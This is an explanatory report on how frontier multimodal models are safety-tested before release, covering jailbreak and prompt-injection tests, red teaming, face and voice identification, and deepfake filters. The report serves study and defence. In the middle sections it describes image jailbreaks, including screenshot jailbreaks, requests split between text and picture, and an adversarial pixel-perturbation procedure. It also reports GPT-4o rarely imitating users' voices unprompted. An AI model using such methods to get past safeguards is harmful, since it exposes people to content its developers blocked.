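# Security risks found in pre-release evaluations of frontier multimodal models

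## What is tested before a multimodal model is released, and by whom?

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes in or produces more than text. People can show it a photograph, talk to it, or let it look at a computer screen and control the mouse. Before a developer releases a leading multimodal model, its own staff and a handful of outside organisations try to hijack the model and get forbidden answers out of it. They also measure how much it could help a criminal who got past its defences. The developer then publishes much of what they found. OpenAI and Anthropic do this in a system card, a document released with the model that describes its safety tests and safeguards. Google publishes the same kind of information in short model cards and much longer safety reports.

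These models mostly take in text, images, speech, video and screenshots. They can produce text, images, video or speech, and in some cases clicks and keystrokes. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a dated index of the company's cards, has separate entries for live spoken conversation, image generation, video, robots and operating a computer. Other models do several of these jobs. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) calls the company's general model "natively multimodal", which usually means that the developer trained one network on several kinds of data together, instead of using a separate program to turn pictures or speech into words first.

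A computer-use agent can take actions as well as answer questions. It receives a screenshot, decides where to click or what to type, receives the next screenshot, and repeats this until the task is done. The agent described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* system card had a remote visual browser, a terminal for running code, and connections to outside accounts such as Google Drive, so anyone who controlled it would control much of its user's work.

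The tests look for three dangers. The first is a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to give the user help its developer trained it to refuse. The second is an indirect prompt injection, in which an agent reads a web page or an email and obeys an instruction that a stranger has planted there. The user is the victim in this case, whereas in a direct prompt injection the user types the instruction to override the rules of the company whose product they are using. The third is harm to people who may have nothing to do with the conversation, as when the model names a passer-by from a photograph or speaks in someone else's voice. An ordinary request is enough to cause this harm. An image can pose any of the three dangers, because it can show a forbidden question in handwriting, a planted command or a stranger's face.

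### The kinds of test, and the testers

The easiest test to run is a fixed set of prompts. For its GPT-6 Astra model, released in September 2026, OpenAI built one from difficult real conversations that its existing models still handled badly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Another set pairs text with images in requests that the model should not fulfil. Fixed sets are easy to repeat on the next model, but they become less useful as models improve. OpenAI dropped two older prompt-injection tests because recent models pass nearly everything in them. A developer can also train a model, on purpose or not, to beat one style of attack. To check for this, OpenAI took half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests from an attacker model that it had kept out of training.

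Red teaming imitates real attackers, who change their approach in response to a model's replies instead of working from a fixed list. Human red teamers at four private organisations attacked Astra's safeguards through a special testing interface, which showed them at which stage a request had been blocked, information an ordinary customer would not get. OpenAI also used other models to attack Astra automatically. One part of this work used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on A100-class chips, counting only the model under attack, and the attackers could read both Astra's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies. This was a harsher test than most outsiders could run, at least in how much the attackers could see.

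Capability tests measure what the model can do, whether or not it would agree to do it. One has 322 questions, some with an image, about virology experiments that went wrong. For each question, the model must pick every true statement from a list of four to ten, and it gets no credit for a partly correct selection. Computer security tests are usually practical exercises in an isolated environment, where the model must break into a program and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof.

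SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic biological risks, supplied those virology questions and also ran its own tests on Astra before release. The other outside testers have their own specialities:

- The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be open by accident, to see whether the model would stay within its task.
- Gray Swan, a company that builds automated attack tools, tested whether instructions hidden in content could redirect Astra during coding, tool use and computer use.
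- Irregular, a security lab, measured attacking skill on real software and hardware.
- Apollo Research looked for deception and sabotage.

Anthropic, for its part, had METR, an independent evaluator, test how far its newest model could speed up AI research.

Outside testers depend on what the developer gives them. SecureBio had generous access to Astra, receiving versions with safeguards on and one with the biological refusals removed, while Apollo had three days. The field is also small, so the same testers work with rival companies. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares eight developers, lists virology tasks developed jointly with SecureBio in Anthropic's entry.

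### One request and its layers

A user could upload a photograph of cell cultures from a respiratory-virus experiment and ask GPT-6 Astra why the virus isn't growing. Either a vaccine researcher or someone preparing a weapon might well ask this. OpenAI lists help with such an experiment among the things it restricts for general users.

As a model-level safeguard, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse such requests or answer only the harmless part, and a stricter version of this behaviour can be switched on in high-risk settings. If Astra begins to answer anyway, system-level safeguards around the model can block the response. A fast classifier checks whether the conversation touches biology or computer security. If it does, a slower model compares the response with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. For higher-risk uses, another classifier monitors the numerical activity inside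 Astra as it writes. When the pattern looks dangerous, the system holds back the text until a separate check clears or blocks it.

A user who keeps trying to get a withheld answer may have their account reviewed, then face tighter limits or a ban. A vaccine researcher whose institution has joined OpenAI's trusted access programme for biology may get the answer, though monitoring continues.

A test of this request could give three quite different results, depending on which safeguards are on. Testing with the classifiers off shows how well the model's training holds by itself. OpenAI ran its safe-completion tests and its main jailbreak tests this way, so a failure in them does not mean that a customer could have got the same answer. Testing with every safeguard on gives a result much closer to what a customer could get, but it doesn't show which safeguard blocked the request. A model that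 complies with every request can therefore pass because of one good classifier, and the weakness appears only when someone gets past that classifier. Testing a helpful-only version, which has no trained refusals, shows what an attacker would gain if every protection failed.

In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues argued that companies should test models both before and after adding safety measures, and complained that most reported only one or the other. They gave the example of GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that had high dangerous capabilities and often complied with harmful requests. A model with only one of these traits is less of a worry. By September 2026 OpenAI was publishing results from all three set-ups for Astra, but mostly on different tests, so readers cannot simply multiply one figure by another.

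Refusals also make a model's ability harder to measure. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, answers 20 wrongly and refuses the other 20, its plain score is 60%. OpenAI counts refusals as correct to get a cautious upper bound, which gives 80%. SecureBio leaves them out, which gives 60 out of 80, or 75%. The scoring method can determine whether a model scores above the expert baseline. On one biology test where that baseline was 80%, Astra scored 63% before OpenAI's correction and 90% after it.

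### Reading the numbers

Safe completion rate is the share of test requests that the model responds to without breaking a safety policy. If a tester sends 200 harmful requests and 6 of the responses break a policy, the rate is 97%. A refusal counts as safe, and so does an answer that helps only with the harmless part of the request.

Over-refusal, the opposite failing, is when a model refuses harmless requests. If the same model refuses 10 out of 200 harmless requests, its over-refusal rate is 5%. Either figure is nearly useless alone, because a model that refuses everything has a perfect safe completion rate. OpenAI therefore plots the two against each other, and SecureBio's refusal test mixes requests the model should refuse with harmless ones.

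Classifiers also over-refuse, sometimes affecting users enough that a company loosens them. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut biology blocks on that model by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false alarms, while still blocking dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. In its *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic accepted that its cybersecurity classifiers would continue to block some benign uses in exchange for a wider safety margin.

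Attack success rate is the share of attacks that reach their goal, and it is the easiest of these numbers to misread. It depends on which attacks the testers chose, how many attempts they allowed and which safeguards were on. If every attempt has an independent chance *p* of working, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1%, that is about 10% after ten attempts and 14% after fifteen. But a 1% rate could also mean that attacks always work in one scenario out of a hundred and never in the others, in which case the rate stays at 1% after fifteen attempts. A single rate can't distinguish these two cases, but Gray Swan's results for one, ten and fifteen attempts help to do so.

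The choice of attacks can affect results more than any other factor. The older GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8% of OpenAI's fixed set of high-risk biology jailbreaks, largely because OpenAI had built the set from prompts designed to beat earlier models. Some results are reported as a defender success rate, where 100% means that no attack worked.

### Capability thresholds

Interpreting a model's score on a virology test requires deciding how much help is too much. Developers try to do this in advance by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. In biology, a model is High if it could give a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, and Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or complete the whole process without human intervention. In computer security,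 OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a Critical model as one that can find unknown flaws and new ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without anyone guiding each step. Anthropic's levels for chemical and biological weapons are similar to OpenAI's biological ones. A model reaches CB-1 if it can give someone with a basic technical background meaningful help in making a known weapon, and CB-2 if it can substitute for the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* explains that the company identifies the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then sets each critical capability level (CCL) at the minimum capability a model would need to follow one of them.

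No test measures these levels directly, so the developers rely on indirect tests and judgement. On the virology questions, OpenAI compares a model's score with 31%, roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile scored. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology while admitting that it lacked definitive evidence, and Anthropic expressed "some uncertainty" when it placed its September 2026 model at CB-1 but below CB-2. The thresholds can also change, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated ones for novel biological and chemical weapons and for the automation of AI research.

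### What the published documents hold

The GPT-6 Astra card starts with forbidden requests, including separate tests for users under 18, then covers images, jailbreaks, prompt injection, health advice and factual errors. Two long parts then examine whether the model stays within what its user has authorised, and whether a monitor could tell if it didn't. The capability tests and the safeguards follow. After the release on 3 September, OpenAI corrected some health scores in the card that a misconfigured test had distorted, and added appendices on two smaller models and on a line of always-on agents.

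Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) runs to more than ninety pages and opens with safeguards and a trusted access scheme called the Fairwind Program. It then covers weapons of mass destruction, computer security and harmful manipulation. For each, it gives threat models, an assessment against Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) and a section on independent testing. Further chapters cover jailbreaks and loss of control. The threshold assessment takes up about eleven pages for manipulation and about two for computer security. The three categories OpenAI assessed for Astra include no threshold for manipulation.

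Both companies organize these documents mainly by type of harm and hardly at all by type of input. The Astra card's section on vision consists of one table and three sentences, and speech has no heading in the main part. Images also appear in the virology questions, and screens appear in Gray Swan's attacks on agents.

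## Can a picture get a model to answer what it would refuse in text?

In 2023, a picture could get a model to answer requests it would refuse in text, and OpenAI built several defences in response. By July 2026, the simpler versions of this attack rarely worked in OpenAI's own image test, where seven of its models responded safely to between 96.6% and 99.9% of forbidden requests that combined text with a picture. However, the test used a fixed set of requests, and an attacker who keeps changing the picture is harder to defend against.

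### Screenshots of old jailbreaks

GPT-4V was the version of GPT-4 that accepted images. By the time OpenAI released it widely in September 2023, ChatGPT users had already written many jailbreaks, often using convoluted reasoning to get the model to act against its training. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) describes a new variant in which the attacker puts part of that reasoning into an image. The image could be a screenshot of written instructions or contain visual cues that the model has to interpret.

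Putting a jailbreak in a picture gets around filters that search the typed message for suspicious wording, a common way of detecting jailbreaks. The message can simply ask the model to do what the picture says. OpenAI concluded that such searches were infeasible for images and that it would have to rely on the model's own ability to recognize what was in them. To test that ability, it converted a large set of known text jailbreaks into screenshots and measured how often the model refused.

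OpenAI also reused requests about self-harm, sex and violence from its tests of GPT-4, replacing up to two words in each with pictures. A photograph of a knife might stand for the word "kill". OpenAI called these pictures image synonyms.

Outside experts found that, even without such preparation, GPT-4V would sometimes write a song or poem praising certain hate figures or groups when given a picture of them without their names. If a user typed the name of a well-known hate group, the model usually refused to write about it.

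### Three ways to use the image

The simplest attack is to put the forbidden request in an image, handwritten or typed, and send it with a harmless text message. The model reads the two together and may answer the request. This only works if the model reads text in images well, and GPT-4V sometimes missed characters or merged two phrases that were close together. Later models read better, which makes the attack easier to deliver but also gives them a better chance of recognising the request.

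A split request divides its meaning between text and an image. A user might type a question about how to make "this" at home and attach a photograph showing what "this" is. Neither half breaks a rule, so a filter that checks the text and the image separately will pass both. The model has to combine them to interpret the question, and at that point it has to detect that the combined request is forbidden.

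Attackers can also alter an ordinary picture so slightly that people see no difference. Given a picture *x* and a typed request *t*, the attacker looks for a change *δ* that maximizes *p*(*y* | *x* + *δ*, *t*), the probability that the model gives the answer *y* the attacker wants. No pixel may change by more than a small limit *ε*, such as 8 steps on a brightness scale of 256. A program calculates how a tiny change in each pixel would affect the probability, adjusts every pixel in the direction that raises it, cuts back any change larger than *ε*, and repeats these steps many times. This method suits pixels much better than words, because words can't be changed by tiny amounts.

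Calculating those pixel changes directly requires the model's internal parameters, which companies like OpenAI keep secret. An attacker can instead prepare the picture on a public model, but it may well not work on the company's model. OpenAI cited research on altered pixels by Qi and colleagues when it introduced the subject of image jailbreaks in 2023, but none of the measured tests it listed for GPT-4V used altered pixels. The tests covered written requests and split ones.

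Attackers can use the same techniques to plant commands for an agent that is looking at a screen. Separate tests for that problem appear later in this report.

### OpenAI's defences, and what the 100% measured

OpenAI added a program that extracts text from uploaded images to catch disallowed requests written in them. A moderation classifier then scores that text, in addition to the check on what the user typed. This is a sensible fix for a screenshot of a question about bombs, but it doesn't help with images that contain no words, such as a picture of a knife, or with text the program fails to extract.

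To train the model to refuse requests split between text and images, OpenAI started with an existing collection of text requests for illicit help and had GPT-4 pick the two most harmful short phrases in each. OpenAI then replaced each phrase with an image from the web, and human reviewers removed examples where the substitution had worked poorly. It also varied the system messages (the instructions a developer gives a model) sent with the requests, so that the model would refuse reliably in different products.

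After this training, GPT-4V refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice in OpenAI's internal tests. OpenAI also wanted refusals to be concise, and the share of requests refused that way rose from 44.4% to 72.2%.

The 97.2% probably makes the model look safer than it is. OpenAI used image synonyms both to build its training examples and to extend its tests, so the model may have been tested on a style of attack it was trained on. For later models, including GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI kept one attacker model out of training, which provides a check on this problem.

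OpenAI reached its internal target of a 100% refusal rate for screenshots of forbidden text requests, according to the GPT-4V system card. The card's other 100% figure, which is easy to confuse with this one, is for "ungrounded inferences", such as guessing a stranger's personality from a photograph, and has little to do with jailbreaks.

The screenshot figure covers the model and its surrounding refusal system together, so it doesn't show what the model would have done alone. OpenAI describes the underlying requests as a "text refusal dataset", which suggests plain forbidden questions more than elaborate jailbreaks. A clean screenshot is also about the easiest image for a text extractor to read. So the result is good evidence that an attacker could no longer get around the launch system's refusals by sending a screenshot of a question it already refused as text. It is weak evidence about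 split requests and no evidence about altered pixels.

### Is text-heavy safety training the cause?

The usual explanation for these failures is that developers teach refusal mostly with text. A multimodal model typically converts an image into numerical vectors before its language component processes them. The vectors for a photograph of a knife may be close enough to those for the word "knife" that the model can discuss the object sensibly, but different enough that a refusal learned from text doesn't carry over.

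OpenAI's experience with GPT-4V fits this account fairly well. Under existing policies, the model refused text requests as well as the text-only GPT-4 did. OpenAI judged that it needed new training data for cases where a harmless image and a harmless sentence combine into a harmful request, and it made that data by turning text examples into pictures. Refusals improved between the early version and the launched one. But OpenAI credits the improvement to general safety progress, the additional training data and the system-level safeguards together, so the published result doesn't show how much the image examples contributed.

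The hate-group finding looks like stronger evidence, because the model refused a name and then accepted a picture, but part of it may be due to the model not recognising some groups and symbols. Testers could also get past the refusals by typing the name of a lesser-known group, with no image. When they showed GPT-4V a Templar cross, it correctly gave the historical meaning but missed that American hate groups have adopted the symbol. Refusal training doesn't prevent this kind of failure, because the model has to recognise a symbol before it can refuse to discuss it.

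If the training is at fault, the developer needs to add more forbidden requests with images, whereas a recognition failure calls for a model that knows more about what images mean. To tell the two explanations apart, one could ask the model to describe each image, keep only the requests whose images it described correctly, and compare its refusals of those requests with its refusals of the same requests in text. Any remaining gap would be hard to attribute to poor recognition. The GPT-4V results don't include such a comparison, so the text-training explanation is plausible but less firmly established than its popularity suggests.

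### OpenAI's image test since 2025

OpenAI introduced its current image test in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which the *ChatGPT agent System Card* places in the same family as o3, one of the company's reasoning models. The test combines disallowed text and images and measures the safe completion rate. This measure is more lenient than the refusal rate used for GPT-4V because a partial answer can pass.

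Wizwand's *Multimodal Safety Evaluation on ChatGPT image input safety evaluations*, a third-party listing of older scores, covers six categories for models up to GPT-5. GPT-4o did worst on illicit content, with 94.6%, and o3 did worst on hate, with 93.5%. The reasoning version of GPT-5 scored at least 96.8% in every category and 100% on attack planning.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July, has the fullest run of recent figures. These are the safe completion rates for the main models in it:

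| Category | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 98.1% | 98.8% | 98.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Extremism | 98.4% | 98.7% | 99.5% | 98.6% | 97.5% |
| Self-harm | 98.4% | 98.6% | 99.9% | 98.3% | 98.9% |
| Erotic content | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.0% | 98.7% | 98.6% |

The two cheaper GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, did about as well as Sol. Luna's 96.6% on extremism was the lowest score overall. OpenAI judged the GPT-5.6 models generally on par with their predecessors and found that the minor declines were not statistically significant.

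The GPT-5.6 table does not include two of the six categories in Wizwand's listing, illicit content and attack planning. These are the most relevant to security because they come closest to a request for help with a crime. The other four mainly cover offensive or distressing material.

In September, GPT-6 Astra generally improved on Sol's results. OpenAI reported one decline, on hate, which was not statistically significant. Sol had scored 99.9% on hate in July, which left almost no room to improve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update on two smaller models, still includes a vision section.

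### What a score near 100% leaves open

A fixed set is good at catching large regressions. If a new model responded safely to only 80% of these requests, OpenAI would know before release that something had gone wrong. Small changes near the top of the scale are much harder to interpret. Suppose the extremism category had 1,000 independent requests. GPT-5.4 would then have given 5 unsafe responses, GPT-5.5 would have given 14 and GPT-5.6 Sol 25. The increase from 14 to 25 could easily be chance, but the increase from 5 to 25 would be hard to explain that way, even though it appears in the table as a drop of only two percentage points.

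High scores may also reflect easy questions. OpenAI scored the same models on difficult text conversations, and GPT-5.1 responded safely to 80.8% of the ones about hate, compared with 98.1% on the image test. GPT-5.6 Sol likewise did better with images than with text in all four categories that have a rough counterpart:

| Category | GPT-5.6 Sol, difficult text | GPT-5.6 Sol, image test |
|---|---|---|
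| Hate | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| Extremism | 96.2% | 97.5% |
| Self-harm | 94.5% | 98.9% |
| Sexual or erotic content | 94.8% | 98.6% |

The image scores are probably higher because OpenAI picked the text conversations for their difficulty but still uses the image test from 2025, not because adding a picture makes the model safer. The text set also includes a gore category, where Sol scored only 70.8%, and the image test does not.

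OpenAI also used past ChatGPT conversations to estimate how often GPT-5.6 Sol would break a policy in ordinary use. It had the model write a new final reply to each conversation and labelled the replies automatically. The estimate for harassment, for example, was about 8.6 violations per 100,000 replies. OpenAI left out all multimodal conversations, so readers of the GPT-5.6 card can compare Sol's behaviour on hard cases with its expected behaviour in real use only for text.

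The biggest gap concerns attackers who adapt. A fixed test set has a limited number of versions of each request, and an attacker can try many more. If a request has eight phrases that a picture could replace, replacing one or two of them gives 36 versions, not counting the choice of pictures. An attacker can also spend several messages on harmless conversation, introduce the image late, and change it after each refusal. A model that handles 99% of a fixed test set safely might resist all of these attacks or very few of them.

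OpenAI tests GPT-6 Astra with adaptive attackers. Each attack can last several turns, and the model succeeds at a given number of attempts only if it avoids unsafe help in every one. Astra did better than earlier models, even though OpenAI had kept these attackers out of training. But OpenAI doesn't mention images in its description of the attackers. Better resistance to persistent typed attacks probably helps against pictures too, given how much of GPT-4V's safety carried over from text, but this test doesn't measure how much.

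Resistance also doesn't always improve from one release to the next. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the system card that OpenAI published in November, reports that OpenAI found both new models worse at resisting jailbreaks than their predecessors and adjusted what they refuse in high-risk areas. Mowshowitz judged that this had partly mitigated the problem. These were declines in jailbreak resistance generally. A similar decline confined to images would be easier to miss, because the fixed image test would catch it only if the set included the kind of picture that had started to work.

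## Can the model identify people, or imitate them?

GPT-4V had some ability to identify people from their faces, and GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT's spoken conversations in 2024, occasionally imitated the user's voice when it replied. OpenAI found both problems in testing and mostly suppressed them. By 2026 the harder problem was model-generated images, because a fake image of a real person can keep doing harm long after the conversation ends. In April 2026, OpenAI tested its image generator with prompts designed to produce forbidden images. Just under 1% of the images broke a policy and got past every check.

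### Faces, places and guesses from looks

OpenAI tested GPT-4V's face recognition on photographs of celebrities and members of Congress from public datasets, and on photographs of its own employees, who represented people with little public profile. In one task, the model had to name a well-known person from a single picture. In another, it received a reference photograph and had to find the same person among other pictures. Matching arguably poses the greater risk to private individuals, because a model can't name someone whose captioned photographs it never saw in training, but it could still help a stalker who has one picture of that person pick them out of a crowd.

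OpenAI trained GPT-4V to refuse to name people or judge whether two photographs show the same person. After this training, OpenAI found that the model refused more than 98% of identification requests and that its accuracy had fallen to 0%. When the model did answer, it presumably gave a wrong name, which protects the person in the photograph but could harm the person named.

Requests to identify a person in an image are hard to screen by intent. Over three months, more than a thousand people tried GPT-4V before its wide release. In a sample of their prompts, 20% asked for general explanations or descriptions of an image, including questions like "who is this?" Most people who ask that are probably just curious, but a stalker would use the same words.

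The model could also guess things about people that a photograph doesn't show. Testers asked early versions to choose between several options and explain the choice, which often brought out stereotypes. When they asked for advice for a woman in a picture, its advice focused on her weight. OpenAI trained the model to refuse questions that call for such ungrounded inferences, such as "who is more dangerous?" and "what job does she have?" It also made the model refuse most questions about age and race, although a picture does give some evidence about these traits and GPT-4V's accuracy on them was similar across demographic groups. OpenAI reasoned that a tool can be equally accurate for everyone and still cause harm when somebody uses it to sort people.

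OpenAI was less concerned about identifying places. It found that GPT-4V could often tell which city a photograph showed but generally nothing more precise, and it did not include location in its list of trained refusals for pictures of people. It reasoned that users would have trouble finding someone's exact location "via the model alone". This was reasonable in 2023, although the city may be enough for someone looking for a former partner who has moved away. The reasoning is less reassuring when applied to an agent with a web browser, which could compare its first guess with maps and street photographs until it finds the building.

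CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, test whether a model can pass as a person. OpenAI tested GPT-4V on public collections of CAPTCHAs but published no score. It warned that an easily available, general-purpose solver would let bots past security measures.

OpenAI's recent system cards give little evidence of how its current models handle faces and locations. None of the four categories in the GPT-5.6 image test measures identification, and none of the model safety and robustness headings in the GPT-6 Astra card mentions identifying people or places. The 98% refusal rate, though good evidence about GPT-4V, is therefore weak evidence about a model released three years later with much better vision and access to tools.

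### Blind users who want faces described

The best argument against broad refusals came from OpenAI's own testing. In March 2023, Be My Eyes, which builds tools for people who are blind or have low vision, began testing a GPT-4V assistant with nearly 200 users. By September, 16,000 testers were requesting about 25,000 descriptions a day. They repeatedly asked what people looked like, including people they met, people in social media posts and themselves. Sighted people get this information by glancing across a room or looking in a mirror. One tester described how much it had meant to hear descriptions of relatives, some of whom had died.

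OpenAI decided to develop a way for the Be My Eyes product to describe faces without naming anyone. This is a sensible limit, because a description gives a blind user roughly what everyone else present can see, whereas a name lets a stranger look up an address or an employer. But a useful description will often mention apparent age or skin colour, which GPT-4V normally refuses to discuss. So the product needs an exception to that rule, and the developer has to decide who qualifies for it.

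Errors are also more serious for these users, who may have no way to notice them. One tester said the model "very confidently" listed an item that was not on the menu. Be My Eyes let users switch from the AI to a human volunteer, which helps when the model fails or when someone wants a second opinion.

Refusing to name people also has drawbacks, and it is hardest to justify for historical figures. OpenAI asked whether a model should be able to recognise Alan Turing, the computing pioneer who died in 1954. Refusing to identify him does not obviously protect anyone's privacy. OpenAI called its refusals for pictures of people "fairly broad but imperfect" and said it hoped eventually to let blind users identify people as sighted people do.

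### A model that borrows the user's voice

GPT-4o used one network to process text, images and sound, so it could take in and produce speech directly. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that in rare cases during testing, the model switched without being asked to a voice resembling the user's. A plausible explanation is that a conversation gives the model two voices to continue, and it occasionally continues the wrong one. A criminal could try to exploit the same ability by uploading a recording of someone's relative and asking the model for a plea for money in that voice.

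OpenAI responded by allowing only preset voices, which it had made with voice actors. It trained the model on example answers that always used the voice specified in the system message, so the model learned to keep to that voice. OpenAI also built a separate classifier that checks the model's speech against the chosen preset during generation and stops the output if the voices don't match. It tested this classifier on other preset voices, human recordings, and clips in which the model had imitated a voice from the prompt.

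| Language of the conversation | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| Other languages | 0.95 | 1.0 |

Recall is the share of wrong voices that the classifier caught, and it caught all of them. Precision is the share of its alarms that were correct. In English, about 4 in every 100 alarms were false.

The classifier's perfect recall in testing doesn't mean it never misses. If OpenAI had tested 300 wrong voices and caught every one, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. OpenAI also counted only "meaningful" deviations from the preset voice and did not define how large a deviation had to be to count.

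The precision figure probably overstates the classifier's performance more, because it depends on how common wrong voices are in the test. If half of the English test conversations contained a wrong voice, the classifier would have raised a false alarm in about 4% of the others. At that rate, if only one real conversation in 1,000 contained a wrong voice, it would raise about 40 false alarms for each correct one. OpenAI did not publish what share of the test conversations contained wrong voices, so outsiders can't calculate how often the classifier interrupts ordinary users. OpenAI acknowledged that its system might disconnect more conversations than necessary when people spoke languages other than English.

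### Recognising a speaker

A model that accepts audio might be able to identify people by voice. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse to do this but allowed it to attribute well-known quotations. The model should attribute "four score and seven years ago" to Abraham Lincoln, whoever recites it, but refuse to name a celebrity who reads out an unremarkable sentence.

GPT-4o also had to handle questions about a speaker's traits. OpenAI wanted it to refuse to judge how intelligent someone sounds but to give a cautious answer about their accent, which is at least audible. It improved on all of these tasks between an early version and the released one:

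| Share of correct responses | Early version | Released version |
|---|---|---|
| Should refuse to identify the speaker | 83% | 98% |
| Should identify the speaker from the content | 70% | 83% |
| Should refuse or hedge a question about traits | 60% | 84% |

The released model failed on about one in six of the requests it was supposed to answer, such as naming the source of a famous quotation, and on one in fifty of those it was supposed to refuse. OpenAI accepted this imbalance to protect privacy. Failing to name a quotation's source seems to do little harm, since a user can easily search for the quotation online, and much less harm than refusing to describe a face to someone who cannot see it.

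OpenAI used a text-to-speech program to convert many of its written safety tests into speech. It scored only a transcript of the model's reply in most of these tests, but it examined the audio when testing for imitated voices. Refusals learned from text carried over well to speech, with the model avoiding unsafe answers in 95% of the text tests and 93% of the spoken ones. However, synthetic speech is unusually clean, so the 93% may not hold for a phone call from a noisy street. Testers noticed that safeguards weakened when there was background noise, an echo or a poor recording, or when someone interrupted the model. OpenAI described this evidence as anecdotal and said its fixes for such problems were still at an early stage.

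### Live voice checks in 2026

OpenAI's newer voice models can listen while they speak, so a conversation no longer divides neatly into turns that a safety system can check one at a time. The company's *GPT-Live System Card* (July 2026) describes checks on both sides of the conversation as it happens. The safety system can redirect or interrupt the model, play a spoken safety message, or show sources of help on the screen. In higher-risk cases, it can end the call.

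OpenAI also improved its tests by using real recordings, shared with consent, of situations that its older voice models had handled badly. It still transcribed the recordings and evaluated the responses for safety, and the results mostly matched or beat those of the older models. With GPT-Live-1, the score for emotional reliance (users becoming too attached to the model) fell from 0.88 to 0.82, but the decline was not statistically significant.

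Red teamers tested the models in several languages, with the surrounding safeguards switched off, for impersonation, speaker identification, guesses about sensitive traits and childlike voices. They found that the models followed OpenAI's policies on voice cloning and impersonation by default. OpenAI focused more on sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm.

This result suggests that people can't easily get an imitation by asking for one, but it is weaker evidence that the model never produces one by accident. OpenAI gave no rate for the finding, and GPT-4o's unprompted imitations were already rare. If a model slips into the user's voice once in 5,000 conversations, a team that holds 1,000 test conversations has about an 82% chance of never hearing it. The result still looks like progress since 2024, when OpenAI relied on a classifier to catch imitations that training hadn't prevented.

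### Fake pictures of real people

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) warns that, without safeguards, the image generator's greater realism could make deepfakes more convincing, including political and sexual images of real people. OpenAI's policies forbid such deepfakes, and the company checks for violations at three points.

If a user uploads a photograph of a colleague and asks the model to undress her, text classifiers examine the request first and should refuse it. If it gets through, a second model, trained to reason about OpenAI's content policies, checks both the wording and the photograph, then checks the finished picture before the user sees it. The final check is the most useful one when the user is careful, because an ordinary photograph and a vague request to change someone's clothes may both look innocent, and the violation may be visible only in the result.

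OpenAI tested these checks by running prompts intended to produce forbidden images through the generator. Another model graded each image by the consensus of ten judgements, and OpenAI then determined which of the forbidden images its checks would have caught. It tested both the standard mode and a thinking mode, in which the model reasons about the request and can search the web before generating an image.

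| Result | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke a policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Bad images caught at the prompt layer | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Bad images caught at the image layer | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Bad images caught by at least one layer | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Bad images missed by both | 27 | 58 |

OpenAI also reports that nearly the same share of outputs was safe in both modes, at 99.1% in standard mode and 99.2% in thinking mode. These totals include the many pictures that never broke a policy, so they measure the checks less well than the share of violating pictures caught, which was 96.1% in standard mode and 87.5% in thinking mode. Thinking mode often turned a bad request into a harmless picture, and the violations that remained may have been subtler and harder to spot.

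The prompt and image layers seem to make mostly different mistakes, which is a good reason to have both. In thinking mode, the prompt layer missed 52.2% of the bad images and the image layer missed 23.1%. If those misses were unrelated, both layers would miss about 12.0%, or 56 images, and they actually missed 58. In standard mode, the same calculation gives 20 and OpenAI found 27, so the misses overlapped a little more than expected.

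The 99% figure applies to a single attempt, so a persistent user has a better chance of getting a forbidden image. The standard mode let through 27 such images in 3,112, or about 0.87%. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, someone who tried 100 similar prompts would have about a 58% chance of getting at least one. OpenAI's monitoring might well lead to action against the account before then, but the test did not measure how often that happens.

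A more serious limitation is that OpenAI combined every kind of violation, from violence to sexual content, in a single result. Suppose 50 of the 685 bad images in standard mode were political fakes and all 27 misses were among them. The table would look the same, even though more than half of them had got through. OpenAI runs additional evaluations for high-risk categories involving minors, but it did not include separate results for minors, real people or political fakes. In November 2026 it released a tool for detecting child sexual abuse material, which it announced in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*.

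OpenAI also did not report how often these checks block harmless pictures, which readers need to know to interpret the 96.1%. Filters meant to stop deepfakes could easily also block a cartoon of a president, a medical illustration or an edited family photograph from the beach.

Some forbidden images don't show people. OpenAI prompted the generator for infographics that might help a novice make dangerous substances such as biological toxins, and a bioweapons expert found a few accurate enough to be potentially useful. In response, OpenAI wrote a separate biology policy for images. It uses the same checking model to enforce that policy on all of the generator's inputs and outputs.

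All of these figures are for still images. A video can fake a person's face, voice and movements together, and a check on individual frames would miss a false confession that is only in the soundtrack. A high detection rate for still images is therefore weak evidence that a developer can police video well.

### Marks that show where an image came from

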